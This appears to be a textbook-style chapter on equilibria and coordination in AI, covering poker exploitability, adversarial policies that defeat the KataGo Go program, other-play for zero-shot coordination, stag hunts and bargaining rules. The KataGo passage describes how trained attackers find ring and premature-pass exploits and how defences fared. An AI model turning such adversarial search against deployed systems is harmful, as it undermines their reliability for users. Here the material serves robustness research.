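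Match results between older poker programs were a poor guide to their exploitability. The best entries in the annual computer poker competition beat one another by tiny margins, yet their exploitability varied widely. Many lost to Cepheus only slowly, although a perfect opponent could have won far more from them. The University of Alberta's 2009 entry did better against Cepheus than its predecessor but was more exploitable, so researchers with only the match results would have mistaken it for a step towards optimal play.

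### An attack on a superhuman Go program

Go has no hidden information, so backward induction could solve it in principle. But it has around $10^{172}$ possible positions, too many for anyone to calculate a strong program's exploitability as Bowling and colleagues did for poker. Researchers can still find a lower bound on that exploitability by training an opponent to beat the program.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) did this to KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo uses a neural network, trained on games the program plays against itself, to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning. It also searches ahead before each move, and the amount of search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions it examines.

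The attacking program, or *adversary*, trained against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but could not see its weights. The adversary started with random play and would have lost every game against the finished KataGo, so Wang and colleagues first trained it against early versions and moved to stronger ones as it improved.

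The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search, after training with only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It lured KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

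The researchers repeated the training against the patched program, this time with about 14% of KataGo's computing power, and got a different attack. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
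|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1 million | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 72% |

The last two rows rest on only 50 games each, but the trend is clear. More search reduces KataGo's weakness without removing it. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Searching 10 million visits can take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

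The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose.

These results are consistent with the minimax theorem because KataGo was not playing close to an equilibrium strategy. If two players take each colour equally often and every game has a winner, the value is a 50% win rate, and an equilibrium strategy would win at least half its games against any adversary. At 4,096 visits, KataGo won under 3% of its games against this adversary, so its exploitability at that setting was at least 47 percentage points.

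When KataGo plays a copy of itself, each copy wins half the games, but a copy using the ring attack would have won about 97%, so self-play left at least 47 percentage points of regret. The convergence proof requires low regret against every alternative strategy. The poker computation updated every decision point on every pass, whereas KataGo learns from a sample of games between very similar players. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that such games may discourage exploration, so that the program settles on a way of judging groups of stones that fails badly on rings. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

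### Attempts to remove the weakness

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a ring attack under way. This stopped the original adversary, which lost all 50 of its games against a later network using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the defended networks, and it won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits.

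Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, training new adversaries against each. The first was the developer's own method, which had by then been running for longer. The second alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The third was a new Go program built around a *vision transformer*, a kind of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's convolutional network works mainly on local patterns, and its developer had suspected that this made it misjudge large rings.

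| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra positions, December 2023 network | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| Extra positions, December 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Extra positions, May 2024 network | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, final attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
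| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones to set up a recapture of one, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. All the other attacks in the table were variations on the ring. People find these variations about equally easy to answer, but a network that had learned to handle one often failed on the next.

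The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the fifth row won only 4% of its games when its opponent used 4,096 visits, compared with 97% for the original adversary against the undefended KataGo. But the improvement was not steady. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' project website, gives a 27% win rate at 65,536 visits for their ring attack on the December 2023 network. After KataGo's developer added positions from that attack and the gift attack to the training, a new ring attack won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network at the same setting.

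A failed attack is also weak evidence of safety. During the nine rounds, three of the attackers did poorly against the versions of KataGo they had trained against. The final attacker beat all of those versions, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck in training. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them, which limited how many different attacks KataGo could learn from.

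Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, got a more encouraging result by mixing convolutional and transformer layers. They played 720 games from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The original adversary beat a purely convolutional network 70.44% of the time and the mixed network 23.91% of the time. The mixed network therefore handles these positions better, but the adversary had not trained against it. Tseng and colleagues' transformer lost only 2.5% of its games to the original adversary at 512 visits, but 78% to a retrained one, even with far more search. The mixed network's loss rate could also rise considerably against an adversary trained to beat it.

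KataGo has since adopted transformers itself. The analysis service AI Sensei, in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, reports that the new networks are significantly stronger and misread complicated fights less often. Greater strength in ordinary games doesn't settle whether a newly trained adversary could still beat KataGo.

Both Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues suggest replacing ordinary self-play with methods designed to approach an equilibrium. Some of these methods train a program against a population of opponents, which may include ones trained specifically to beat it. Neither group tried such methods on Go. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of several of them in a two-player game. For each finished program, a new program was trained to beat a frozen copy of it. Nearly all the finished programs were harder to exploit than the single-player program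 they started from, but each eventually lost more than half its games to the program trained against it. The author concludes that none was close to an equilibrium. Those losses rule out an exact equilibrium, but how close a program came depends on the margin.

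## Choosing the same lever without talking

Two players in separate rooms face the same ten levers, and each pulls one without knowing the other's choice. Each gets 1 if they pull the same lever and 0 if they don't. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer et al., 2020) uses this game to introduce the problem of cooperating with a stranger. Unlike poker and Go, the game is easy to solve at a glance, so a lack of calculating power cannot explain a bad result.

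The game has ten best equilibria, one for each lever that both players could pull. Each gives a reward of 1, the most possible, so neither player could gain by switching. In the worse equilibria, both players choose uniformly at random from the same group of two or more levers, and neither can do better by switching alone. The expected reward is 1/2 for a group of two levers and 1/10 for all ten. Counting single levers as groups, the game has 1,023 equilibria.

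If one player follows the equilibrium "both pull lever 4" and the other follows "both pull lever 7", they get 0. The equilibria are incompatible, like those of the two drivers. The interchangeability proof fails at the same two steps as it did for the drivers, because Column now wants Row's payoff to be high.

The payoff guarantee fails for the same reason. Column still cannot gain by leaving an equilibrium $(x^*, y^*)$, but when the payoff is shared, this means that

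$$u(x^*, y) \le u(x^*, y^*) \quad \text{for every } y.$$

The equilibrium payoff is now the most that Row can get from $x^*$, rather than the least, as in a zero-sum game. A player who always pulls lever 4 gets 1 at best and 0 at worst.

The security level is 0.1. A player who pulls a lever at random matches the partner one time in ten, whatever the partner does. No other mix guarantees more, because some lever must have a probability of 0.1 or less, and the partner might pull that one.

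Getting better at solving the game does not close the gap between 0.1 and 1. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) cites Marschak and Radner's 1972 observation that any outcome with the highest payoff in a common-interest game is an equilibrium. A program can find all such outcomes by reading through the payoff table once. Here it finds ten, all equally good. To choose among them, the player needs a fact about the partner that isn't in the table. The gap also grows with the number of levers. With a hundred, the best equilibria still have a payoff of 1, but the security level is 0.01.

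### Why strangers should pull the worse lever

Now suppose one of the ten levers pays 0.9 when both players pull it, while the other nine still pay 1. The players also have no shared names for the levers, so one player's "lever 4" may be the other's "lever 7". They can both recognise the 0.9 lever by its payoff, but they can't tell the other nine apart.

A player who wants one of the nine can only pick at random. Two players who do this match one time in nine, for an average of about 0.11. If both pull the 0.9 lever, they get 0.9 every time. Mixing the two plans doesn't help. If both pull the 0.9 lever with probability $p$ and otherwise choose at random from the nine, they average

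$$0.9p^2 + \tfrac{1}{9}(1-p)^2,$$

which is highest at $p = 1$. The odd lever would remain the best choice for such strangers even if it paid only 0.12.

Pulling the 0.9 lever still earns nothing if the partner pulls one of the other nine. If the partner pulls the 0.9 lever with probability $p$ and otherwise picks at random from the nine, the 0.9 lever is the better choice when $p$ is above about 0.11. So a player needs only a little confidence that the partner has reasoned the same way.

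Self-play never leads to this choice, because a pair that trains together can settle on one of the nine levers and score 1. Hu and colleagues therefore proposed a different training goal, *other-play*. It uses the *symmetries* of a game, which are the ways of relabelling its parts that leave the game unchanged. In the game with one odd lever, any reshuffling of the nine equal levers is a symmetry. Write $\phi(y)$ for the strategy $y$ after the relabelling $\phi$. Self-play looks for the pair of strategies with the highest $u(x, y)$. Other-play looks for the pair with the highest

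$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\, u(x, \phi(y)),$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\phi$ is the average over all the symmetries, each with the same weight.

A pair that has learned to pull lever 4 has a self-play score of 1. Its other-play score is 1/9, because a random relabelling turns the partner's lever 4 into each of the nine interchangeable levers equally often. A pair in which one player pulls lever 4 and the other pulls lever 7 has a self-play score of 0, but its other-play score is also 1/9. A pair that pulls the odd lever scores 0.9 under both measures, because no symmetry moves that lever.

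The argument for other-play is that this score measures how well two strangers will do. In symbols,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\, u(x, \phi(y)) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi_1, \phi_2}\, u(\phi_1(x), \phi_1(\phi_2(y))) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi_1, \phi_2}\, u(\phi_1(x), \phi_2(y)).$$

The first equality holds because relabelling both players' levers in the same way doesn't change the payoff. The second holds because a random relabelling followed by a fixed one is still a random relabelling. The last expression is the average payoff when each player relabels independently. If two designers train their programs separately and share no labels, each is equally likely to end up with any relabelled version of a strategy, so they should expect this average payoff. Hu and colleagues conclude that other-play is the best learning method for both designers to adopt, and that neither would gain by being the only one to abandon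 it.

During other-play training, each player sees the game with its own random relabelling, which changes every episode. Hu and colleagues ran each method on the lever game 30 times. Self-play agents scored 1 with their training partners but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs. Other-play agents pulled the 0.9 lever and scored 0.9 with both kinds of partner. Other-play also raised cross-play scores in Hanabi.

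This argument assumes a kind of agreement between the designers, since each expects the other to use other-play. Without that agreement, a different choice can be right. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, point out that an agent trained to do well with a population of self-play agents would choose at random from the nine levers. It would average about 0.11 when paired with those agents, while an other-play agent would get nothing.

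### When other-play has more than one answer

Treutlein and colleagues formalized the informal idea of "no shared labels" that Hu and colleagues relied on as the *label-free coordination game*. Its players are designers, and each designer's strategy is a learning algorithm. Each designer gets a copy of the same cooperative game with the names of its options, observations, states and players shuffled at random. The designer runs the algorithm on that copy to train a team, then keeps only one member. These members then play together in the original game, and every designer receives the team's payoff. The problem is to find the algorithm that earns the highest average payoff when every designer uses it.

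Other-play doesn't always solve this problem. Treutlein and colleagues show why with a game that has two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players get 1 if they pull the same lever and −1 if they don't. After the first round, each player sees which lever the other pulled.

Nothing distinguishes the levers at the start, so both players choose at random and average 0 in the first round. If they mismatch, each player can then tell "my lever" from "your lever", but they will mismatch again whether both stay with their own lever or both switch. The best they can do is choose at random again, which averages 0.

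If they match, however, they can use the lever they both chose as a reference point. They can both repeat it or both switch to the other one, and either plan guarantees another match. Players match in the first round half the time, so two repeaters average 0.5 over the whole game, and so do two switchers. But when a repeater meets a switcher, a match in the first round always leads to a mismatch in the second, so they average −0.5.

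Other-play gives the two plans the same score. A relabelling that swaps the levers swaps them in both rounds, so it leaves "repeat" and "switch" unchanged. Other-play therefore removes the arbitrary choice between levers but leaves an arbitrary choice between two incompatible equilibria. When Treutlein and colleagues trained 320 pairs with other-play, 51% learned one plan and 49% the other. Cross-play scores between separate runs averaged −0.03, close to the 0 that an even split predicts. The researchers suspect that the same kind of arbitrary choice explains some of the points other-play still lost in Hanabi cross-play.

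With ten levers instead of two, this difficulty disappears. After a match, players who switch must choose among nine other levers with nothing to tell them apart, so only repeating the same lever guarantees a second match.

This depends on what counts as a symmetry. Harsanyi and Selten's theory of equilibrium selection (1988) also requires that a solution not depend on arbitrary labels. Treutlein and colleagues argue informally that, when the ten-lever game is translated into that theory's terms, the levers can be relabelled separately in each round. The players then can't distinguish the lever they just matched on from the rest, so they choose at random in both rounds. With the same payoffs of 1 and −1, they average −1.6 over the two rounds, compared with −0.7 for players who use what they saw. The extra symmetries in Harsanyi and Selten's theory prevent the players from using a successful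 match, but other-play has too few symmetries to rule out one of the two plans in the two-lever game.

### Breaking ties

Treutlein and colleagues have every designer rank other-play's solutions by the same rule. Each designer trains several policies with other-play, scores them, and keeps the one with the highest score. Equivalent policies must get the same score, whatever names the designer uses. To ensure this, the researchers renumbered the levers in each record of play by order of first appearance, starting from 0. They then fed the records to a neural network with random weights and averaged its outputs to get the score. The network needed no training on the game because it only had to be the same for every designer.

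They tested this on the two-lever game and on a game with three levers and three rounds. In the first two rounds of the three-lever game, the players get 1 if they match on either of two levers and −1 otherwise. In the last round, one player has an extra task that earns both players 1. This task is there to tell the players apart, so that after a mismatch they can follow a rule such as "the player without the extra task switches". The best possible averages are 0.5 in the two-lever game and 2 in the three-lever game.

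| Policies each designer trained | Cross-play average, two levers | Cross-play average, three levers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (other-play alone) | −0.03 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 1.90 |
| 32 | 0.50 | 1.97 |

Training more policies helps because a designer can keep the top-ranked solution only if at least one run finds it. Treutlein and colleagues also prove that other-play with a suitable tie-breaking rule is the best possible algorithm for the label-free problem, and that no designer gains by switching to another algorithm while the others keep using it.

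They nevertheless regard it as an unsatisfactory solution to Hu and colleagues' problem, because a random network that all the designers share is itself a convention, and zero-shot coordination is supposed to work without one. The rule's choices can also look strange. Of the 20 random networks the researchers tried on the two-lever game, 16 ranked "switch" above "repeat", which would have had players abandon a lever as soon as it had worked.

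The three-lever game is harder. Every solution that other-play finds picks one player to switch after a mismatch. That works only if both designers have picked the same player, and there is no obvious reason to pick either. Treutlein and colleagues think sensible strangers would choose at random instead. Under the payoffs above, two players who did this and repeated their choice after a match would average 1.5. Other-play excludes this policy because 1.5 is less than 2, so the tie-breaking rule is never applied to it. Yet 1.5 is well above the 0.90 that other-play earned in practice without a shared rule.

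Treutlein and colleagues therefore propose that designers should share only high-level ideas for an algorithm, not code, parameters or random seeds. They admit that the line between a high-level idea and a detail is vague, and they do not define it formally. A preference for simple plans might count as a high-level idea, and it would favour "repeat". They also accept that tie-breaking could work where a central authority can recommend a rule to everyone.

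### What identical strategies guarantee

If every designer uses the same algorithm, the programs may all follow the same strategy, and one designer might wonder whether to depart from it. Emmons and colleagues consider a common-interest game in which the players have interchangeable roles and all use one strategy that no small shared change can improve. They prove that no player can then raise the payoff by changing strategy alone, however large the change, so the shared strategy is a Nash equilibrium.

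The proof is by contradiction. Suppose one player could raise the payoff by switching to some option $a$. Now let all $n$ players move a tiny probability $\varepsilon$ to $a$. The chance that exactly one player switches is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$, while the chance that two or more do is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. When $\varepsilon$ is small enough, almost all of the effect comes from single switches, which raise the payoff on average. The small shared change would therefore be an improvement, which contradicts the assumption that no such change is.

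Emmons and colleagues illustrate the result with two identical self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and the other going to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same one. If each taxi independently serves the work group with probability $p$, the average payoff is $1 + 2p(1-p)$, which peaks at 1.5 when $p = 1/2$. Neither taxi can improve on this alone, because when the other chooses each group half the time, both options average 1.5. To reach 2, both taxis must change, so that one always serves the home group and the other always serves the work group.

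Such an equilibrium is also unstable, because if one taxi becomes slightly more likely to choose work, the other should always go home. Emmons and colleagues prove that, apart from certain special games, a best shared strategy is vulnerable to small joint changes of this kind if and only if it involves chance. They then generated common-interest games with random payoffs for 2 to 5 players, each with 2 to 5 options. The best shared strategy they found involved chance in 36% to 60% of these games, depending on their size. In games where the highest payoffs always come from choosing the same option, it never did. Games with random payoffs are not a sample of real tasks, so the percentages mainly show that the problem doesn't require a contrived game.

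The best shared strategy can also be to always choose the same action. In another of their examples, ten robots each choose $a$, $b$ or $c$. They get 1 if all choose $a$, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses $b$ and the other nine choose $c$, and 0 otherwise. If identical robots aim for the higher payoff, their best option is for each to choose $b$ with probability 1/10 and $c$ otherwise. Exactly one robot then chooses $b$ only about 39% of the time, so they should all choose $a$. As with the 0.9 lever, the robots do better by accepting a slightly lower payoff that doesn't require them to break a symmetry.

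However, Emmons and colleagues' result does not determine which lever strangers should pull, because their theorem concerns symmetry between players, not between levers. The players act identically when both pull lever 4, and they also do so in the nine other best equilibria of the original game. If a designer's program pulls lever 4, a partner running the same program has no reason to deviate, but someone else's program may pull lever 7.

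### Levers with names

Real levers have positions, colours and signs of wear, and people can use these to coordinate. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined two friends who have lost each other in New York City and must each decide where to wait. The payoff is the same wherever they meet, but some places stand out to both. An option that stands out in this way is called a *focal point*.

In *The Nature of Salience* (1994), Mehta, Starmer and Sugden tested how well this works. Some people simply answered questions such as "Name any flower", while others tried to give the same answer as a partner. The table below shows the most common answers, taken from lecture slides by Geurts (2015), and the chance that two people from the same group would match. These chances are calculated from the listed answers alone, so the true chances are somewhat higher.

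| Question | Commonest answer when coordinating | Share giving it freely | Share giving it to coordinate | Chance of a match, free | Chance of a match, coordinating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any flower | Rose | 35.2% | 66.7% | 16% | 47% |
| Any year | 1990 | 6.8% | 61.1% | 2% | 39% |
| Any colour | Red | 33.0% | 58.9% | 27% | 42% |
| Any positive number | 1 | 4.5% | 40.0% | 3% | 21% |

There are infinitely many positive numbers, so two people picking at random would almost never match, yet pairs who tried to match would have done so about a fifth of the time. The most common free answers were 7 for the number, 1971 for the year and blue for the colour. All three changed when people tried to match, so they were not just guessing their partners' favourites. The number 1 isn't especially popular, but it is the first positive number, and a partner looking for a number that stands out is likely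 to notice that too. The year 1990 was presumably recent at the time.

These focal points help people coordinate in a way that equilibrium analysis leaves out. But even the best of them is less reliable than the 0.9 lever is for two players who both reason about payoffs. Someone who says "rose" matches two partners in three. If matching on a focal lever had a payoff of 1 and partners chose it two times in three, the expected payoff would be 0.67, less than the 0.9 from pulling the odd lever with a partner who reliably does the same. Focal points also depend on a shared background, which the British and French drivers lacked.

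Hu and colleagues set focal points aside because they come from outside the game, in labels that mean something to both players. Excluding them is a reasonable way to isolate the problem, but it makes the lever game harder than many real games. Focal points are also not sharply separate from the game itself. The payoffs in the two-lever game don't favour repeating a successful lever over switching, so if repeating seems more natural, it is because it stands out.

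### Playing more than once

Players who meet repeatedly can make their own focal points. *Learning How to Cooperate* (Crawford and Haller, 1990) studies the best way to do this when players have identical preferences but neither knows how the other will choose among the equilibria. In its examples, the players use earlier rounds as a precedent.

Suppose the players in the original game of ten equal levers see each other's choices after every round. They match in the first round with probability 1/10, and if they do, they can keep pulling the same lever. If they don't, the two levers they pulled are now distinct from the other eight. Each player can toss a coin to choose between those two, which gives them a 1/2 chance of matching in every round until they do. On average they mismatch 1.8 times before their first match. Over 100 rounds they can expect about 98 points, compared with 10 if they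 chose at random from all ten levers every time.

Matching can be easier with three levers than with two. With three, a mismatch leaves exactly one lever that neither player has pulled, so both can choose it and be sure to match in the second round. With two, there is no such lever, and the players have to keep choosing at random. In some of Haller and Crawford's examples, players do best by sometimes making an early choice that is certain to give a lower payoff in that round than another choice would, in the hope of creating a useful precedent.

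Goyal and Janssen examine Haller and Crawford's account and ask how far perfectly rational players can ensure coordination by learning. The game with two levers and two rounds suggests a limit, since players can read the same precedent as a reason to repeat or to switch. In a longer game, that misunderstanding would matter less, because they would see the new mismatch and could try again.

Learning from precedent also requires that the players see each other's choices and can tolerate early failures. If two drivers met repeatedly and each tossed a coin to choose a side of the road, they would crash once, on average, before agreeing on a side.

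## The stag hunt and the division of a sum

In the game with ten equal levers, every match was equally good, so the players cared only about matching. In many other games, players also care which equilibrium they reach. Two hunters may both prefer one equilibrium but avoid it because aiming for it is risky. Two people dividing a sum of money each want an equilibrium that leaves the other with less.

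### Hunting with an uncertain partner

The *stag hunt* comes from an example that Jean-Jacques Rousseau gave in 1755. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare without knowing what the other will do. They can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Someone who hunts stag alone wastes the day, which costs 1.2 in the version below:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
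|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 |
| Hunt hare | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |

The stag hunt has two equilibria in which the hunters make the same choice: both hunt stag, or both hunt hare. Both hunters prefer the first, so some authors would call this a common-interest game. Under the strict definition it is a mixed-motive game, because when the hunters choose differently, only the stag hunter takes a loss.

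If the partner hunts stag with probability $p$, hunting stag averages

$$p - 1.2(1-p) = 2.2p - 1.2,$$

while hunting hare always pays 0. Stag is therefore better only if $p$ is above 1.2/2.2, or about 0.55.

A hunter who doesn't know what the partner will do can hunt hare, which guarantees a payoff of 0. This is the security level, because any mix that includes stag loses on average against a partner who hunts hare. If both hunters play for the guarantee, they reach an equilibrium, as they would in a zero-sum game. But here each would get 1 at a different equilibrium, where both hunt stag.

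Harsanyi and Selten named the two attractions in their theory of equilibrium selection. Joint stag is *payoff-dominant* because it gives every player a higher payoff than joint hare. Joint hare is *risk-dominant* because a hunter loses 1.2 by abandoning it alone, but only 1 by abandoning joint stag alone. In a symmetric game like this one, the risk-dominant choice also has the higher average payoff against a partner who is equally likely to choose either action. Here, hare averages 0 and stag −0.1.

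Stag hunts vary widely in how much confidence they require. The table below compares the version above with three others. Marris, Gemp and Piliouras (2023) give a standard textbook version in *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games*. Robert Aumann used the next one in 1990. The last is from *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), where the players are language models that choose either to "query" or to work "locally".

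| Version | Both choose stag | Stag alone | Hare against stag | Both choose hare | Stag is better if $p$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First table | 1 | −1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Marris and colleagues | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Aumann | 9 | 0 | 8 | 7 | 0.88 |
| *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* | 0.55 | −0.10 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.90 |

Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority, so by their theory rational players choose stag in all four versions. This conclusion is easier to accept at 0.50 than at 0.90. But in 1995 Harsanyi argued that theorists should not assume payoff dominance.

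Mistakes can also favour the risk-dominant equilibrium. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), which tests language models in stag hunts, cites a 1993 result by Kandori and colleagues that persistent small shocks can lead a population to this equilibrium in the long run. Suppose 100 hunters with the payoffs in the first table meet at random and nearly always choose what would have been best against the previous round's population. If they all hunt stag, 46 must switch by mistake in the same round to make hare the better choice, whereas 55 must switch to make stag better if they all hunt hare. When mistakes are rare, 46 simultaneous mistakes are far more likely than 55, so over a long enough time the population mostly hunts hare. But even 46 simultaneous mistakes could take longer to occur than any real population lasts, and until then the hunters will stay with whichever choice they started with.

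### Whether talking helps

Aumann argued that when hunters in his version of the stag hunt agree beforehand to hunt stag, the agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do" (quoted in Charness 2000, *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*). A hare hunter there gets 8 if the partner hunts stag and 7 if not. A hunter who plans to hunt hare therefore still wants the partner to hunt stag, and will promise to hunt stag too, just as an honest stag hunter would.

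Aumann's argument does not apply to the first table, where a hare hunter gets 0 whatever the partner does and so gains nothing by misleading anyone. The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin suspected that talk would help even in Aumann's version.

Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, tested both kinds of game on 160 people in Manchester. Each person played ten rounds, each against a new opponent. In half the sessions, both players first announced which option they intended to choose, but could then choose the other.

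| | Safe option always pays the same | Safe option pays more if the partner takes the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both took the risk, no announcements | 2% | 5.5% |
| Both took the risk, with announcements | 70% | 18.5% |
| Players chose differently, no announcements | 30% | 27% |
| Players chose differently, with announcements | 13.5% | 47% |

People made much the same announcements in both games but followed them less often in the second. When both players had announced the risky option, over 96% of choices matched the announcement in the first game and fewer than half did in the second. Talk still had some effect in the second game, so Aumann's conclusion was too strong, but his explanation fits the large difference between the games. Announcements also made mismatches more common in the second game, so more people took the risk alone.

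### Fifteen people and the lowest effort

With more players, the same problem gets much harder. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, ran a stag hunt with seven levels of effort instead of two choices. Crawford (1991) describes the design in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*. Groups of 14 to 16 students each chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking. In every round, a student earned, in dollars,

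$$0.60 + 0.20 \times (\text{lowest effort in the group}) - 0.10 \times (\text{own effort}).$$

Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 earned $0.10 if anyone else chose 1. Every outcome in which all the students choose the same effort is an equilibrium, and they all prefer the one at 7. Choosing 1 guarantees $0.70, which is the security level.

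After each round, the students learned the group's lowest effort. Most groups later played some rounds in which effort was free, followed by rounds in which it had a cost again. Some of the students finished by playing in pairs.

| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Groups of 14 to 16, effort costly | 72% at the lowest effort by round 10 |
| Same groups, effort free | 84% at the highest effort at once, 96% by round 5 |
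| Same groups, effort costly again | 84% at the lowest effort by round 5 |
| Pairs, same partner every round | 90% at the highest effort by round 7 |
| Pairs, new partner every round | No clear trend |

The students understood the payoffs, because nearly all of them chose 7 when effort cost nothing. But this choice did not persist once effort became costly again.

A simplified version with only efforts 1 and 7 shows why group size matters. Choosing 7 is better if the chance that all the others choose 7 is above 1/2. With one partner, a player needs to be more than 50% sure that the partner will choose 7. In a group of 15, if each of the other 14 chooses 7 independently with probability $r$, the condition is $r^{14} > 1/2$, so $r$ must be above 0.95. In pairs, neither effort is risk-dominant, which fits the lack of a trend among students who kept changing partners. Students with a fixed partner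 had a further reason to choose 7, since a high choice in one round could encourage the partner to choose higher in the next.

The collapse depended on the payoff rule as well as on group size. In a second set of experiments that Crawford reports, payoffs depended on the group's median effort, so one cautious person could not ruin the result for everyone. Nearly all of these groups, which had 9 or 27 people, settled on whatever median they happened to have in the first round, whereas the groups whose payoff depended on the lowest effort fell to the lowest level wherever they began.

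Later experiments have mostly found the same failure in games where payoffs depend on the lowest effort. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2025) calls the evidence overwhelming and cites only a few exceptions.

### Dividing a sum

In the *Nash demand game*, two players can divide a sum of 1. Each writes down a demand without seeing the other's. If the demands add up to 1 or less, both get what they asked for. If they add up to more, both get nothing.

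Every exact split, with demands $x$ and $1-x$, is an equilibrium. If player 1 demands 0.7 and player 2 demands 0.3, for example, either would get less by asking for less and nothing by asking for more. Unlike the hunters, the players have no option that guarantees a positive payoff. The partner might demand the whole sum, so the security level is 0.

Suppose player 1 expects to get 60% of the sum and player 2 expects an equal split. Together they demand 110%, so they get nothing. If instead player 1 expects an equal split and player 2 expects player 1 to get 60%, they demand 90% and leave only 10% unclaimed. Mismatched expectations do the most harm when each player expects the split that favours them.

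The players might try to avoid this by working out which split is fair. That is easy if both value money the same way, but suppose player 1's utility from a share $x$ is $x$ and player 2's utility from the rest is $\sqrt{1-x}$. Player 2 is easier to satisfy, since a quarter of the money gives player 2 half the utility of the whole sum.

Nash's 1950 solution is the split that maximizes the product of the players' gains over no agreement. That product is $x\sqrt{1-x}$, where $x$ is player 1's share. It is largest when its square, $x^2(1-x)$, is largest, at $x = 2/3$.

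The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution (1975) gives both players the same fraction of the most they could possibly gain. Each could gain at most 1, so the condition is

$$x = \sqrt{1-x}, \quad \text{or} \quad x^2 + x = 1,$$

and player 1 gets about 0.618.

If player 1 follows Nash's bargaining solution and player 2 follows Kalai and Smorodinsky's, player 1 demands 0.667 and player 2 demands 0.382. The total is about 1.05, so both get nothing, even though they agree about each other's utilities and their proposed divisions differ by less than 5% of the money. If they swapped rules, they would demand 0.618 and 0.333, and each would get what they demanded.

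A player who is unsure of the partner's rule should usually ask for less. If player 2 follows either of these two rules, player 1 is certain to get 0.618 by demanding it. Demanding 0.667 is better on average only if player 1 is more than 93% sure that player 2 follows Nash.

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, compare these rules with two others. Applied to this example, the four give:

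| Rule | Chosen split | Player 1's share | Player 2's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Highest total utility | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| Nash | Highest product of gains | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equal fractions of each player's greatest possible gain | 0.618 | 0.382 |
| Egalitarian | Highest gain for whoever gains less | 0.618 | 0.382 |

Each rule has some merit, so better reasoning will not necessarily lead both players to the same one. For example, one might want a rule that doesn't depend on the units in which utility is measured. If player 2's utility were $2\sqrt{1-x}$ instead, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky shares would stay the same, but the utilitarian rule would give player 2 everything and the egalitarian rule would raise player 1's share to 0.83.

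One might also want the split not to depend on options nobody would choose. Suppose a law caps player 1's share at 0.7, which still allows both Nash's split and Kalai and Smorodinsky's. Nash's split stays the same, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule cuts player 1's share from 0.618 to 0.497 because player 1's greatest possible gain has fallen. However, if new outcomes become possible without changing either player's greatest possible gain, Nash's rule can leave a player worse off, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule never does.

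### Agents trained to be fair in different ways

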